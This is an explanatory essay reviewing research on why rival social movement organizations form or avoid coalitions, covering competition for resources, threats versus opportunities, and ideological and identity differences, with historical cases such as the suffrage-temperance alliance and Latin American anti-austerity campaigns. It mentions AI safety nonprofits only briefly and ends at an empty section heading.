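# When Rival Movement Organizations Form Coalitions: Research Findings and the Case of AI Safety Groups

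## What is a coalition, and why is it hard for organizations that share a cause?

In a social movement coalition, separate organizations pool resources for a shared goal while each stays independent. Trade unions, churches, environmental lobbies and peace groups have all formed coalitions, some for a single march and others for decades. Nonprofits that try to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence have begun to do so too. Sociologists and political scientists study coalitions partly because they bring numbers, one of the few kinds of power a movement has, and partly because groups with the same cause often fail to cooperate. Van Dyke and Amos (2017), in *Social movement coalitions*, reviewed this research and found coalitions in virtually every movement, along with several campaigns that failed where no coalition formed. They cite the sociologist Paul Almeida's comparison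 of protests against free-market reforms in five Latin American countries, which found that movements did better where activists had built broad coalitions.

### Movement organizations and the ways they combine

The standard vocabulary comes from the American sociologists Mayer Zald and John McCarthy. Their 1979 working paper *Social Movement Industries*, which became a book chapter in 1980, defined a social movement as a set of opinions and beliefs in a population that represent preferences for changing some part of the social structure or the way a society distributes rewards. A movement in this sense is distinct from movement organizations, the formal groups that adopt its preferences as their goals and try to realize them. Zald and McCarthy had in mind groups with membership lists ("however faulty"), a written document describing their structure, and aims that reach beyond one town.

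Such organizations can combine more or less tightly. In a merger, two or more become a single organization, by consent or by hostile takeover. The American Federation of Labor and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, once rival union bodies in the United States, merged in 1955. In a federation, the units keep their identity but hand over certain decisions to a common body, as tenant groups in New York City did when they wanted to present a united front to the state legislature. In a loose network, local groups share news and help each other informally, without any agreement. A coalition falls between a network and a federation. Its members commit money, staff or supporters to a joint task, but each can leave, and nobody can overrule a member on its own affairs. In practice these categories overlap, since a coalition that hires staff and adopts voting rules starts to resemble a federation.

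Movement organizations rarely merge. Drawing on the political scientist James Q. Wilson, Zald and McCarthy argued that leaders and their core supporters care more about keeping their organization alive than about the efficiency a "managerial technocrat" would seek by combining small groups. They added that a movement with many organizations may recruit more widely, try more tactics and be a harder target for the authorities. Proposals to merge tend to come up when a movement is shrinking and its groups may not survive separately. When victory looks close, groups coordinate without worrying about merging.

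Groups can share a goal without forming a coalition. Whittier, in *Rethinking Coalitions*, classified relations between movements by whether their ideologies and identities are congruent, neutral or opposed, and by whether they work toward a shared goal, have no dealings, or work against each other. Only two of the nine combinations count as coalitions, those in which congruent or neutral groups work toward a shared goal. Her main case is the campaign against pornography in the United States in the 1980s, in which feminists and religious conservatives both took part. Other writers had treated this as the one well-known coalition across opposed ideologies. Whittier, who calls the two camps collaborative adversaries, found that they had no earlier ties, did not coordinate strategy, never agreed on a common account of the problem, and kept most of their limited contact hidden.

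Coalitions can be within-movement, such as an alliance of several abortion-rights groups, or cross-movement, such as the Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network, which united unions and environmental groups for ten years. Partners from different movements seldom compete for the same members, but they may know little about each other and differ in class or culture. Van Dyke and Amos also cite work by Brian Obach suggesting that labor and environmental groups in the United States cooperate less because the federal government handles their concerns in separate policy arenas. Partners from the same movement have few of these problems, but they depend on the same supporters.

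### Rivals in the same industry

Zald and McCarthy based their argument on a comparison with business. Just as firms that offer similar products make up an industry, organizations with similar goals make up what they called a social movement industry. An organization that works beyond its local area needs money for staff, travel and offices. Unless it can coerce people, it has to appeal for that money, and its appeals reach much the same sympathizers as those of other groups in the industry. Groups that "ought" to cooperate because they have similar goals are therefore in basic competition for donations, time and loyalty.

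They also compete for symbolic dominance, the two authors' term for being the group whose programs, tactics and leaders sympathizers regard as best. Officials add to the rivalry by preferring to deal with organizations that ask for less change. The groups they pass over then accuse the accepted ones of selling out.

Organizations that share a cause can come into conflict with little ideological disagreement. One example is the quarrel between the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the long-established American civil rights organization, and its former legal arm, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund. The Fund separated from the NAACP in 1957, under pressure from the tax authorities, so that gifts to it would stay tax-deductible. Few people noticed, and for the next 22 years donors often took the two for one group, so money meant for one went to the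 other. In 1979 the NAACP decided to try to stop the Fund from using its initials to raise money.

Competition between groups is more bitter when they demand more of their members. If groups demand little, one person can support several, and someone who has given once becomes a more likely target for the next appeal. About 30 percent of the members of Common Cause, a citizens' lobby, also belonged to the League of Women Voters. When a faction left the Sierra Club after losing arguments about tactics and founded Friends of the Earth, the Sierra Club lent the new group its mailing list, and the two later ran joint activities. When groups demand heavy commitment, however, a person who joins one is lost to the others. The Black Muslims and the organization that Malcolm X founded after leaving them fought each other to the point of murder.

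Organizations that ask little of members usually cope with competition by specializing. One sues, another lobbies, and a third marches, so a committed supporter has a reason to pay dues to all of them. *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries*, a later article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, tested this on protest organizations in the peace, women's and environmental movements and found that competition did lead them to specialize in both goals and tactics. This is good evidence that such organizations are rivals, but it doesn't show whether rivals refuse to join coalitions.

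The industry argument implies that groups with similar goals should compete vigorously, yet, as its proponents acknowledged, open conflict is fairly uncommon and cooperation is widespread. Research on coalitions sharpens this puzzle, because compatible beliefs are among the things that most help groups join forces. Two organizations that agree about the problem and the remedy can easily plan a campaign together, but a donor can also support one in place of the other. In Whittier's scheme, coalition partners can be as close in ideology and identity as niche competitors, her term for rival organizations within one movement. The difference is whether they work together. *Coalitions of Contention* (Levi and Murphy 2006) compares successful and failed attempts to build coalitions for the 1999 Seattle protests against the World Trade Organization, and concludes that common interests and a common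 framing were necessary but not sufficient.

Zald and McCarthy offered a partial solution. Groups with similar goals should find it easier to agree on who does what when their specialties are different but compatible than when they use the same tactics. During the Freedom Rides of 1961, in which activists rode buses through the American South to challenge segregation, the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) supplied riders and the NAACP helped to defend them in court after local police arrested them. *Niche Activism* (Levitsky 2007), a study of LGBT organizations in Chicago, gives the idea some support, finding that specialization helped to produce a unified movement identity. Still, Zald and McCarthy's 1979 paper presents untested hypotheses with illustrations from American history, and a different choice of cases might have made competition look worse.

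### What a group gains by joining and what it pays

The most obvious benefit of a coalition is greater numbers. In 2022 Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed the state's protection of abortion rights. According to the movement magazine Convergence, the coalition against it, Kansans for Constitutional Freedom, brought together more than 40 organizations, including civil rights groups, healthcare providers and religious groups, and spent over $10 million within a few months. One victory is not enough to tell how much the coalition contributed, because the amendment might have failed without it. A comparison of 14 protest events described by Van Dyke and Amos provides somewhat better evidence. Turnout was higher when one partner led the planning and the others concentrated on bringing people.

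Partners also bring skills and assets that a group lacks. In Los Angeles, Korean immigrants and African Americans formed a coalition over public space. The Korean side had more money, and the African American side had more organizing experience and more ties to other organizations. *Mechanisms of Coalition Formation* (2023), on the abortion rights movement before the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Roe v. Wade*, describes how this need becomes acute when a group moves to a new political venue, for example from the legislature to the courts. The group finds that it lacks what it needs to succeed there and looks for another group that has it.

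Coalitions also offer legitimacy and information, which are harder to count. Members can lend each other credibility and share news through overlapping contacts. Politicians often want to know who speaks for a movement, so a group in an alliance they recognize gets a hearing it might not get alone.

Coalitions also have drawbacks, beginning with the staff time and money they require. Someone has to attend the meetings, and Levi and Murphy describe coalitions as needing constant management of conflict among members and would-be members. The burden tends to fall unevenly. The NAACP, for example, strained its resources to defend riders in an action that CORE had organized. Zald and McCarthy expected that the dominant organization in a movement would generally contribute more than its proportional share to large joint events, since the results benefit every group whether or not it contributed.

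A group may also lose some control over its own aims. The Ogoni, an indigenous people of the Niger Delta in Nigeria, mainly wanted autonomy and indigenous rights. To win the support of international organizations such as Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International, they played those demands down and campaigned mostly against environmental damage and economic exploitation. Political scientist Clifford Bob, whose study Van Dyke and Amos summarize, found that such partners can help a movement succeed. Neighboring peoples with similar grievances failed to find any, largely because they lacked a leader as skilled with the media as the Ogoni's Ken Saro-Wiwa. The Ogoni may therefore have been sensible to compromise, but as the weaker partner they made most of the changes.

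Joining a coalition can also weaken the public profile that a group's fundraising depends on. A supporter who sees forty groups under one banner has little reason to remember any of them, so leaders try to cooperate while still looking distinctive. Finally, a group can be criticized for its choice of partners. In Whittier's account, the severe form of this problem comes only from collaborating with "the enemy", which can bring criticism and even splits within a group's own movement. She finds that ordinary coalitions set off milder disputes about tactics and the use of resources. Lobbyists face a less public form of this problem. *Interest group competition and coalition formation*, which draws on interviews with lobbyists about six issues before the US Congress between 1999 and 2002, models their choice as a trade-off between the extra resources an alliance with a competitor brings and the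 risk that members and friendly legislators will dislike its terms.

### The conditions that tip the balance, and the part of structure

Nearly every movement offers these gains and costs at any time, yet coalitions form only at some times and among some groups. Most explanations turn on four conditions:

- threats and opportunities: a loss that groups expect if they do nothing, or a political change, such as a new ally in office, that makes success likelier;
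- ideological distance: how far groups differ about the problem, its remedy and acceptable tactics;
- resources: whether groups have money and time to spare;
- brokers: people or organizations with ties to groups that otherwise have none.

Van Dyke and Amos list five factors, four of which correspond to these conditions: institutional environment, ideology (with culture and identity), resources, and social ties. They warn that the factors usually work in combination. They also point out that few scholars have studied coalitions on the political right, so the list rests mainly on studies of progressive movements.

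The fifth factor is organizational structure, meaning how a group divides its work, chooses its leaders and reaches decisions. A coalition needs each member group to send someone who can attend meetings and speak for it. This is easier for organizations with a clear division of labor, or with professional leaders who have time to attend, than for groups that decide everything together. According to the same review, Gretchen Arnold's 1995 work on feminist coalitions traced part of their difficulty to a contradiction between how coalitions operate and the nonhierarchical structure that some feminist ideologies require.

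*Social movement organizations and coalitions* (Borland, 2008) examined 47 women's organizations active in Buenos Aires between 1983 and 2003. The study used qualitative comparative analysis, which finds combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. Three combinations accounted for 90 percent of the cases in which a group took part in a coalition. In the first, groups engaged in confrontational protest. In the second, they had broad goals and involved non-members in their work. In the third, they were inclusive and had a formal division of labor that let them send representatives. A division of labor therefore counted only when groups were also inclusive, and many groups joined coalitions without relying on one.

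Shaffer (2000), in *Coalition work among environmental groups*, surveyed leaders of environmental organizations and found that coalition work was more likely in groups whose professional leaders had ties to other movement organizations. Because this finding combines professionalism with ties, it is hard to tell how much professionalism matters by itself. Groups with active members and groups that used inside tactics, meaning work through official channels, were also more likely to take part in coalitions. The result on tactics seems at odds with the Buenos Aires study, where confrontational protest was one of the ways groups came to join coalitions. Perhaps the tactics matter less than whether potential partners use them too, but neither study is enough to show this.

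Structure may matter even less once a coalition is running. *The Impact of Social Ties on Coalition Strength and Effectiveness* (2011) followed activists from the battered women's movement in St. Louis for 16 years and compared three coalitions they took part in. The quality of the relationships among the people in a coalition was an important influence on its strength.

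## Do threats bring rivals together more than opportunities do?

Organizations' structures change slowly, so they can't explain why groups that kept apart for years begin to cooperate at a particular moment. To explain the timing, researchers ask whether the groups were responding to a threat, such as a bill that would close abortion clinics, or to a political opportunity, such as the election of a sympathetic government. Studies of coalitions report threats much more often than opportunities. Whether threats also have a stronger effect is harder to establish, because the two often occur together and researchers sometimes classify the same event differently.

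### How each could change a group's decision

*The Role of Threat in Collective Action* (Almeida 2019) separates threats from grievances, the everyday troubles that a community may put up with for decades. A threat makes an existing grievance worse or creates a new one. The four main kinds of threat Almeida finds in the literature are economic trouble, damage to health or the environment, the erosion of rights, and repression by the state. Scholars' list of opportunities is older and includes conflict within the elite, access to institutions, shifts in electoral alignments, influential allies, and a decline in repression.

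Either a threat or an opportunity could lead a group to join a coalition. Suppose that joining would raise a group's chance of success from 10 to 30 percent, and that the group values success at 100 units. The coalition is then worth 20 units to it. If the staff time, money and independence it would give up are worth 25 units, the group stays out. If a hostile bill doubles what the group stands to lose, so that success is worth 200 units, the coalition is worth 40 and the group joins. A friendly new majority in the legislature can have the same effect. If it raises the coalition's chance of success from 30 to 50 percent, while a group on its own still has only a 10 percent chance, the coalition is again worth 40 units, even with success valued at 100.

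This arithmetic does not make threats more powerful than opportunities. The usual argument that they are comes from psychology. In 1978 the American sociologist Charles Tilly proposed that a threat tends to produce more collective action than an opportunity of the same size. Twenty years later David Snow and colleagues linked a similar idea to prospect theory, which holds that a possible loss moves people more than an equal gain. But these scholars were writing about collective action in general. A threat that leads each group's supporters to protest does not necessarily lead the groups to form a coalition, and a threatened organization may spend all its resources on its own survival.

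Another possible reason is specific to coalitions. Groups that want to stop something need to agree only that it should stop, but groups with a chance to win something have to agree on what to ask for. They may also quarrel over credit, and an organization that officials favor may do better by negotiating alone. If so, threats should unite rivals more easily even when the stakes are equal.

### Sixty years of campus protest

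Van Dyke (2003), in *Crossing movement boundaries*, tested these ideas on 2,644 left-wing protest events at American colleges between 1930 and 1990. She used event-history methods, which estimate what makes an event more likely at a given time, to study when student organizations protested together. The threats she considered included hostile politicians at different levels of government, such as governors and presidents. She also distinguished coalitions within a single movement from coalitions across movements.

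Van Dyke's central finding is that local threats were associated with coalitions within a movement, while threats to several constituencies were associated with coalitions across movements. This makes sense if groups join only when they expect to lose something themselves. When a college moves against one cause, the groups devoted to that cause have reason to combine, but other groups can stay out. A hostile president may alarm peace activists, civil rights groups and supporters of labor at the same time. Although this study most clearly supports the importance of threats, Van Dyke also found that coalitions were more likely when resources were plentiful, and that multi-issue organizations such as Students for a Democratic Society helped bring other groups together.

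Unlike accounts of a single campaign, the study includes protests that one group held alone, so Van Dyke could examine what distinguished the joint protests from the rest. Its main limit is that a student group gives up very little by joining a rally with another group. Student groups rarely have salaries to pay or donors to keep, so the rivalry that Zald and McCarthy described, over money as well as members, hardly applies to them. A threat strong enough to bring student groups together for a rally might not persuade two national organizations to run a joint campaign for two years.

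Case studies of older organizations show the same pattern. According to a 2002 study by Jo Reger that Van Dyke and Amos summarize, chapters of the National Organization for Women in Cleveland had divided along class lines but came together with other groups in the city when opponents of abortion tried to close local clinics. In Ohio, AIDS and the rise of the Christian Right, a conservative religious movement opposed to gay rights, led gay men and lesbians to collaborate more than they had before, according to Van Dyke and Cress's study of the state's gay and lesbian movement from 1970 to 2000. AIDS in the United States struck gay men far more than lesbians, but the Christian Right opposed both, which may partly explain why they saw a common danger.

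Other cases fit the pattern less well. *Alliance Building across Social Movements* (Beamish and Luebbers 2009) examines a campaign against Boston University's plan to build a high-security laboratory for research on dangerous diseases in the Roxbury neighborhood. The threat was local, yet the coalition included groups from different movements. Roxbury's environmental justice activists, who campaign against the unequal burden of pollution and other hazards on poor and minority communities, began the protest after university officials allegedly belittled their questions at a public forum. Peace and anti-weapons groups from across the Boston area soon joined them. The federal government was paying for the laboratory as part of its biodefense program, which gave these groups their own reason to oppose it.

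Labor disputes are another exception. Van Dyke and Amos cite research by Marc Dixon and Andrew Martin showing that threats from employers helped unions win allies, including politicians and religious and civic groups, and that these allies gave more money and food. A strike at one employer is local, and a church has no wages at stake, so the size of the area under threat seems to matter less than how many groups see the threat as their own concern.

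### Money and the pro-choice movement

*Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement* (Staggenborg 1986) makes the most influential argument that both threats and opportunities bring rivals together. American organizations that supported legal abortion formed coalitions in response to threats, such as proposals to cut abortion funding under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. They also formed coalitions when the outlook improved, such as when states loosened their abortion laws.

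Staggenborg's explanation is partly financial. Supporters give more to the movement as a whole when victory or defeat seems near. Each organization then has less reason to fear that a rival's gain will be its loss. It can also afford to assign staff to a joint campaign, and there is urgent work to do. Once the pressure eased, the groups went back to competing for money and members, and old disagreements became harder to manage.

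If this is right, threat and opportunity work through the same channel, and treating them as opposites would be a mistake. But danger and donations rose together in the movement she studied, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed. A group might have joined out of alarm even without extra money.

Staggenborg also found that groups were least likely to bridge even small ideological differences when they were competing hard for resources and success looked remote. A threat can therefore be too great to unite rivals. In the earlier arithmetic, if a coalition raises the chance of winning only from 1 to 2 percent, doubling the stakes adds almost nothing to its value. Groups have to believe that they could win together, and that belief usually depends on a political opening.

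### Repression, crisis and war

Research on more extreme situations mostly supports the view that danger unites groups. In a 2008 study, Paul Chang found that the South Korean government's repression of protest spurred alliances within the democracy movement. Repression gave opponents of the government who had pursued separate causes a common enemy and a shared interest in being able to protest at all. This is surprising because repression also makes meetings more dangerous, which should make alliances harder to organize.

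In a chapter of Van Dyke and McCammon's *Coalition Building and Social Movements* (2010), Borland found that political and economic crises in Argentina led some women's groups to overcome differences of ideology and identity and work together. Groups in the same city did not all respond to these crises in the same way. An economic crisis gives groups a shared grievance, but it can also leave them with less money and time for joint work.

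Another chapter in the same volume, by Ellen Reese, Christine Petit and David Meyer, examines how quickly an American movement arose against the war in Iraq. Its title names two causes, threats and "movement crossovers", meaning activists who came to the antiwar cause from other movements. War clearly threatens many constituencies at once, which fits Van Dyke's finding about cross-movement coalitions. But the war threatened the whole country, including thousands of organizations that never joined an antiwar coalition, and the crossovers help explain which ones did. The coalition later declined after Democrats won the White House and many supporters no longer saw a threat, which suggests that danger from the other side matters.

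These studies all begin with a severe threat, so they can show that coalitions sometimes follow one. They are less useful for judging whether threats unite rivals more than opportunities do, because none of them compares the threatened movement with a similar one that had just gained an opportunity.

### Threat and democracy in Latin America

Almeida (2010) comes closer to such a comparison in *Social Movement Partyism*, which studies alliances between opposition parties and social movements in Bolivia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Nicaragua and Uruguay. The main threat was free-market policies. Under pressure from foreign debt, governments cut public spending, raised prices and taxes, and sold public services. The main opportunity was democratization, which reduced repression, gave legal recognition to more organizations, and created opposition parties that needed voters and could act within parliament.

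Governments imposed severe cuts across the region in the 1980s, setting off a wave of protest. The protests produced few lasting alliances between parties and movements, since competitive elections were new in most of these countries and many parties were only beginning to organize. In the 1990s governments started to sell off utilities and other services. By then voters in many places had been through several elections, and opposition parties often joined the protests. In Almeida's own count of 281 campaigns against austerity between 1995 and 2001, more than 40 percent involved at least two distinct groups of challengers. Without an equivalent figure for the years before democracy, we can't tell from this count how much democratization contributed.

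The best evidence comes from two periods in El Salvador. The Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN) was a guerrilla army until the civil war ended in 1992, and then became a political party. Between 1995 and 1997, the government began to privatize telecommunications, pensions and electricity distribution. Unions protested, but the FMLN was preoccupied with elections and internal splits, and no strong alliance formed. All three were privatized. From 1999 to 2003, health workers' unions held two long strikes against the partial privatization of public health care. By then the FMLN was the largest opposition party. Its legislators introduced a bill that the unions and their allies had drafted, and its mayors and members joined marches of between 15,000 and 200,000 people. The government suspended its plans.

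Privatization threatened public employees in both periods, so the threat alone can't explain the difference. The party's stronger position seems to have been decisive, and both health campaigns began in the months before legislative elections, when the FMLN had the most to gain from a popular cause. But Salvadorans had also come to see privatization as more of a threat after prices rose following the earlier privatizations. Opposition to privatizing health care grew from 55 percent in 1997 to 87 percent by early 2003, which made the alliance more attractive to a party looking for votes.

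In Bolivia, opportunity and threat together helped produce a coalition. Electoral reforms in the 1990s had made it easier for new parties to win local office and seats in congress. One of them, the Movement Toward Socialism, grew out of the coca farmers' unions, and its leader, Evo Morales, also headed the largest of those unions. In May 2005 congress approved a 32 percent tax on foreign energy companies, well below the 50 percent that protesters had demanded. Four days later the party called a meeting of peasant, labor and indigenous organizations, which agreed on a pact to mobilize nationwide. They probably could not have acted so fast without the existing ties between the party and the unions.

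Nicaragua shows how an opportunity can divide allies. The Sandinista party lost power in 1990 but kept close ties with unions and student groups from its years in government. In 1997 its affiliated unions threatened a general strike, which the party called off after winning concessions from the government. Two years later the party's leader, Daniel Ortega, made a pact with the president, and movement activity declined. The party could bargain with the government in ways its allies could not, so it had less need for them to protest.

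Almeida chose countries in which alliances of this kind had formed. A party and a union are also not rivals in the way two environmental charities are, because the party wants votes from their shared supporters while the union wants dues or strike action. His cases are therefore better evidence of how threat and opportunity combine than of what makes close competitors cooperate.

### How government sorts potential partners

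Some features of politics affect coalitions for decades without any change that would count as a threat or an opportunity. One is the American government's separation of labor from environmental policy, which Brian Obach calls policy segmentation in his chapter of the volume edited by Van Dyke and McCammon. The Department of Labor handles a toxic chemical while it endangers workers inside a factory, and the Environmental Protection Agency handles it once it escapes into a river. Unions and environmental groups therefore build up contacts and expertise around different agencies and have few occasions to meet.

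Segmentation also affects opportunities. A sympathetic new official at the Department of Labor may help unions but offers environmental groups little, so the two seldom have an opening at the same time. A president who wants to cut regulation of every kind can threaten both. This may be one reason researchers find broad threats behind cross-movement coalitions more often than broad opportunities, although the studies above did not test it.

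International agreements can instead draw groups into one arena. Van Dyke and Amos cite two studies of labor coalitions against the North American Free Trade Agreement, the 1994 treaty between the United States, Canada and Mexico. They argue that such agreements threaten workers in several countries at once and give them a common place to bring their complaints. Scholars of the European Union make a similar point about its institutions.

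Nonprofit tax law is the second structural factor in Obach's chapter. In the United States, a charity that receives tax-deductible donations may do only a limited amount of lobbying and may not support candidates for office. Unions can lobby much more freely and can take some part in elections. These rules complicate some joint campaigns, but the groups can often divide the work so that the charity stays within its lobbying limit and takes no part in supporting candidates.

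### Is threat the stronger force?

More studies link coalitions to threats than to opportunities. Van Dyke and Amos list eleven studies that found coalitions more likely under threat, three that found this for opportunity, and five that found it for both. Elsewhere they cite five more that found a combination, so threat appears in 21 of these 24 studies and opportunity in 13. On this evidence threats are the more common trigger, but a count of studies can't show which has the larger effect. The count may also favor threat because researchers who choose campaigns that coalitions fought will usually find something the coalition was fighting against.

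The boundaries between the categories also shift. In 2010 Almeida listed influential allies among the main opportunities that democratization creates. In his 2019 chapter he classified them as resources instead, partly because activists can go out and find them. A church that supports a protest would thus be an opportunity in the first scheme and a resource in the second. Repression is also hard to classify, since scholars call it a threat when it rises and an opportunity when it falls. And a single study can involve several causes. The alliance between American suffragists and the temperance movement appears on the list of threat studies, although the suffragists had also changed their arguments to suit their new partners.

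Threats also depend on perception, since people have to recognize a harm, decide who is to blame, and believe that organizing is the best response. Almeida suggests that activists have more persuading to do when a danger grows slowly, as with pollution or creeping authoritarianism. Leaders who want a coalition have good reason to call the situation an emergency, so a scholar who later identifies the threat from their speeches and leaflets may be recording a sense of danger that the coalition partly created. Measures that don't rely on activists' accounts, such as which party holds the governor's office, are less prone to this problem, but they can't show whether anyone felt threatened.

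A threat that is the same everywhere can't explain why groups respond in one place and not in another. In 2006 a bill in Congress that would have made life more dangerous for undocumented immigrants set off three months of demonstrations in hundreds of American cities. Almeida cites a study of four low-income cities in California's Central Valley, which found that protest lasted much longer where there were already many activist organizations. Mobilization also seems to depend on some hope of being heard. Doug McAdam and colleagues compared 11 oil and gas pipeline projects across 16 developing countries and found that conflict most often arose where there was both a threat, such as environmental damage, and an opportunity, such as public consultation with affected communities. Both studies are about protest, so their results may not apply to coalitions between organizations.

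Repression is the hardest case for the claim that threats unite rivals. It can bring opponents together, as it did in South Korea, but it can also frighten them into silence or push part of a movement toward violence. In El Salvador in the 1970s, the military regime held four fraudulent elections in a row and met peaceful protest with force. Many supporters of the center-left opposition gave up on elections and backed armed revolutionaries. In Syria and Libya, movements that had begun peacefully in 2011 turned to military tactics after the state attacked them. A partner that takes up arms becomes a much riskier ally for organizations committed to nonviolence, even though both now face a greater threat.

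## How much disagreement can a coalition bear?

A threat can lead groups to overlook their differences, but some differences are easier to overlook than others. Scholars often use "ideology" for disagreements over goals, tactics, and over who belongs to a cause and may speak for it. Some findings that seem to conflict come from studies of different kinds of disagreement.

### Goals, tactics and identity

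Groups differ over goals when they want different things or explain the problem differently. Beamish and Luebbers cite a comparison of two campaigns over pesticides. Latino farm workers organized around their own exposure, while white, middle-class environmentalists were concerned about wilderness and consumers. A pesticide that breaks down before the crop reaches the shops could satisfy those concerned about consumers and still poison the workers who spray it. Groups can also share goals but rank them differently. Sapiro (2020) points out in *Power and Fragility of Social Movement Coalitions* that ranking matters most when resources are tight, because partners then have to choose among their goals.

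Groups that agree completely on a goal can still split over tactics. In 1882 the Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU), an American women's organization that campaigned against alcohol, formed an alliance with the Prohibition Party. The WCTU's local strength helped the party gain votes in the 1884 presidential election, although most women could not vote. The alliance then faded as the two groups diverged over how to achieve prohibition. According to Sapiro, the division between a movement's radical wing and its moderates is most often over strategy and tactics.

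Collective identity is members' shared sense of who "we" are and who is outside. Differences over identity are harder to see in a group's published program. Two organizations may want the same law and favor the same methods, yet refuse to share a platform because one doesn't accept that the other can speak for the people affected. Differences over identity may partly explain the gap between AI safety groups and AI ethics groups.

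### Suffragists and temperance women

In the campaign for women's right to vote in the United States, temperance women looked like obvious allies. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU), founded in 1874, was the country's largest women's organization by the late nineteenth century, according to the Library of Congress (2023). By the 1890s it had 200,000 dues-paying members and local unions in all but the most isolated rural areas, according to a Macmillan history textbook. The suffrage associations had nothing comparable at the local level.

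Van Dyke and Amos summarize a 2002 study by the sociologists Holly McCammon and Karen Campbell, which found that suffragists and the WCTU did not work in coalition at first because they had conflicting ideas about gender roles. Many suffragists had argued that women should have the vote because they were men's equals and deserved the same rights. They later changed their rhetoric to emphasize the differences between men and women, arguing that women had special knowledge that would be valuable in politics. This gave them more common ground with WCTU activists, and the two groups began working in coalition.

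The new argument resembled one that the WCTU's president, Frances Willard, was already making. As early as 1884 she argued, under the slogan "home protection", that women needed the vote to protect home and family. She also saw the vote as a means to prohibition. In 1887, according to the history site Evanston and the 19th, she hailed the women of Kansas, who could vote in municipal elections, as the vanguard of voters who would advance the prohibition platform. Frances Willard House's *Continuing Willard's Work* contrasts the WCTU, which sought reforms on many fronts, with the National American Woman Suffrage Association (NAWSA), the main suffrage body, which had only one issue. So the partners still had different reasons for wanting the same law, but their accounts of what women were like conflicted less than before.

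Political defeat probably contributed too. The study is among those that link coalitions to threat, and suffragists faced repeated setbacks. A suffragist account in Infoplease's *Women's Suffrage* counts 480 campaigns to persuade state legislatures to put suffrage to voters, and describes the years from 1870 to 1910 as a wait for an hour "that never came". In 1896 suffragists lost a referendum in California. The liquor business, which feared that women would vote for prohibition, also opposed both movements.

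The Communication Initiative's summary of *Out of the Parlors and into the Streets*, a separate study by McCammon, lists significant defeats among the conditions that led suffragists to adopt a new tactic, the parade. Defeat may also have led them to change their arguments. If they did so because they kept losing and needed wider support, their new agreement with the WCTU was a step between defeat and alliance rather than a separate cause. Suffragists also had reasons unrelated to temperance to choose their arguments carefully. McCammon (2000), in *Stirring Up Suffrage Sentiment*, found that suffragists' framing and resources helped to explain where state suffrage organizations emerged.

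The association with temperance hurt suffragists. Opponents in Oregon used voters' fear of prohibition as an argument against votes for women, according to the Oregon Secretary of State's *Coalitions and Related Movements*. The new rhetoric did not bring suffragists closer to every group. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about their research, describes coalitions with labor unions as especially difficult because suffragists, who were largely native-born, white, and middle-class, had a political outlook that fit poorly with labor's. Suffrage organizations also sometimes accepted support without returning it, which broke up partnerships.

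A similar change came before the 1955 merger of the American Federation of Labor (AFL) and the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO). Daniel Cornfield and McCammon, in a chapter of the volume that Van Dyke and McCammon edited, showed that the two merged only after the AFL had broadened its policy agenda, which brought it nearer to the CIO's more expansive goals. The Ogoni in Nigeria adapted as the weaker partner, but the AFL was the larger body, so the stronger partner sometimes adapts too. A merger also requires more agreement than a coalition does, because the members end up with a single policy. We can't tell from one merger whether the two federations would have stayed apart if their agendas hadn't converged.

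### Who may act for whom

Many American women's organizations in the early 1970s had similar aims but did not form coalitions across racial and ethnic lines. Benita Roth, in another chapter of the same volume, found that this was because of a widely shared belief that people should fight for causes in which they have a direct stake, and that others should not act on their behalf.

Here a shared belief kept the groups apart. It gave white feminist groups a principled reason to leave Black women's concerns to Black women's organizations, and it gave Black organizations a principled reason to keep white feminists out of their decisions. Neither side had to dislike the other or object to its program, so anyone who compared only their stated aims would have expected them to cooperate. Such a principle can also be an excuse for neglect, and it is hard to tell from the groups' own explanations how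 often it was.

Paul Lichterman's 1995 study of Green activists and local groups opposed to toxic pollution describes a barrier to coalition that has even less to do with stated programs. The Greens had what he called a personalized style of commitment, in which activism expresses an individual's own values. The anti-toxics groups had a communal style, in which activists act as loyal members of a community. One environmental group would not join a coalition because it saw activism as an individual project, even though it shared its potential partners' goals and believed in multiculturalism. Beamish and Luebbers report Lichterman's conclusion that the two styles were largely incompatible unless both sides reflected on their habits and compromised.

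Activists can differ in their style of handling disagreement. When Beamish and Luebbers interviewed opponents of the Boston laboratory, peace activists from outside Roxbury freely criticized their own organizations. Roxbury's activists seldom gave a personal opinion on a disputed point and told the researchers to ask their leader. Such deference looks undemocratic to people used to debating every decision, while public complaints look like betrayal to people who put loyalty first.

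Class can produce similar misunderstandings. Fred Rose, who studied unions and environmentalists, found that working-class movements emphasize tangible, immediate gains such as higher pay, while middle-class movements tend to emphasize universal values and slower methods such as education and lawsuits. A union may therefore see environmentalists as unserious, and the environmentalists may see the union as selfish, even when both want the same factory to clean up.

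Groups can change their style to suit a partner, just as suffragists changed their arguments. The Raging Grannies, a Canadian movement of boisterous older women, wanted to work with Indigenous environmental activists. According to May Chazan's research, as summarized by Van Dyke and Amos, they moderated their tactics, adopted mainstream dress, made room for Indigenous activists at their gatherings and lent resources to Indigenous protests. A group gives up less by changing its style than by dropping a goal, but it first has to notice that its style is the problem.

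### Different reasons for the same demand

Other research casts doubt on whether partners need a common ideology at all. Jeffrey Haydu's 2012 study of the clean food movement in the late-nineteenth-century United States, as Van Dyke and Amos report it, found organizations that took a range of political actions together against adulterated food while explaining the problem quite differently. Members of the Farmers' Alliance in the West saw a threat from big business in the East. The WCTU argued that impure food gave people diseased appetites and led them to drink. The National Consumers' League argued that women's role as protectors of the household required them to take political action on food.

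Haydu concluded that these differences "helped make a broader coalition possible" and that the movement had not needed to overcome them with one inclusive message. Each organization could appeal to its own members in terms they already accepted. A western farmer with no interest in temperance could support clean food because he resented eastern companies. A single official explanation might have lost either him or the WCTU.

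The WCTU appears in both Haydu's study and McCammon and Campbell's, which helps show why the studies reached different conclusions. The farmers' complaint about eastern business did not contradict temperance women's beliefs, but the suffragists' earlier claims about gender did. In Whittier's terms, the ideologies of the clean food partners were at least neutral toward each other. On this reading, partners can work together more easily when their reasons for a demand are unrelated than when they are contradictory. Clean food was also a single demand, which the groups could pursue without agreeing on anything else.

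### Loose and close coalitions

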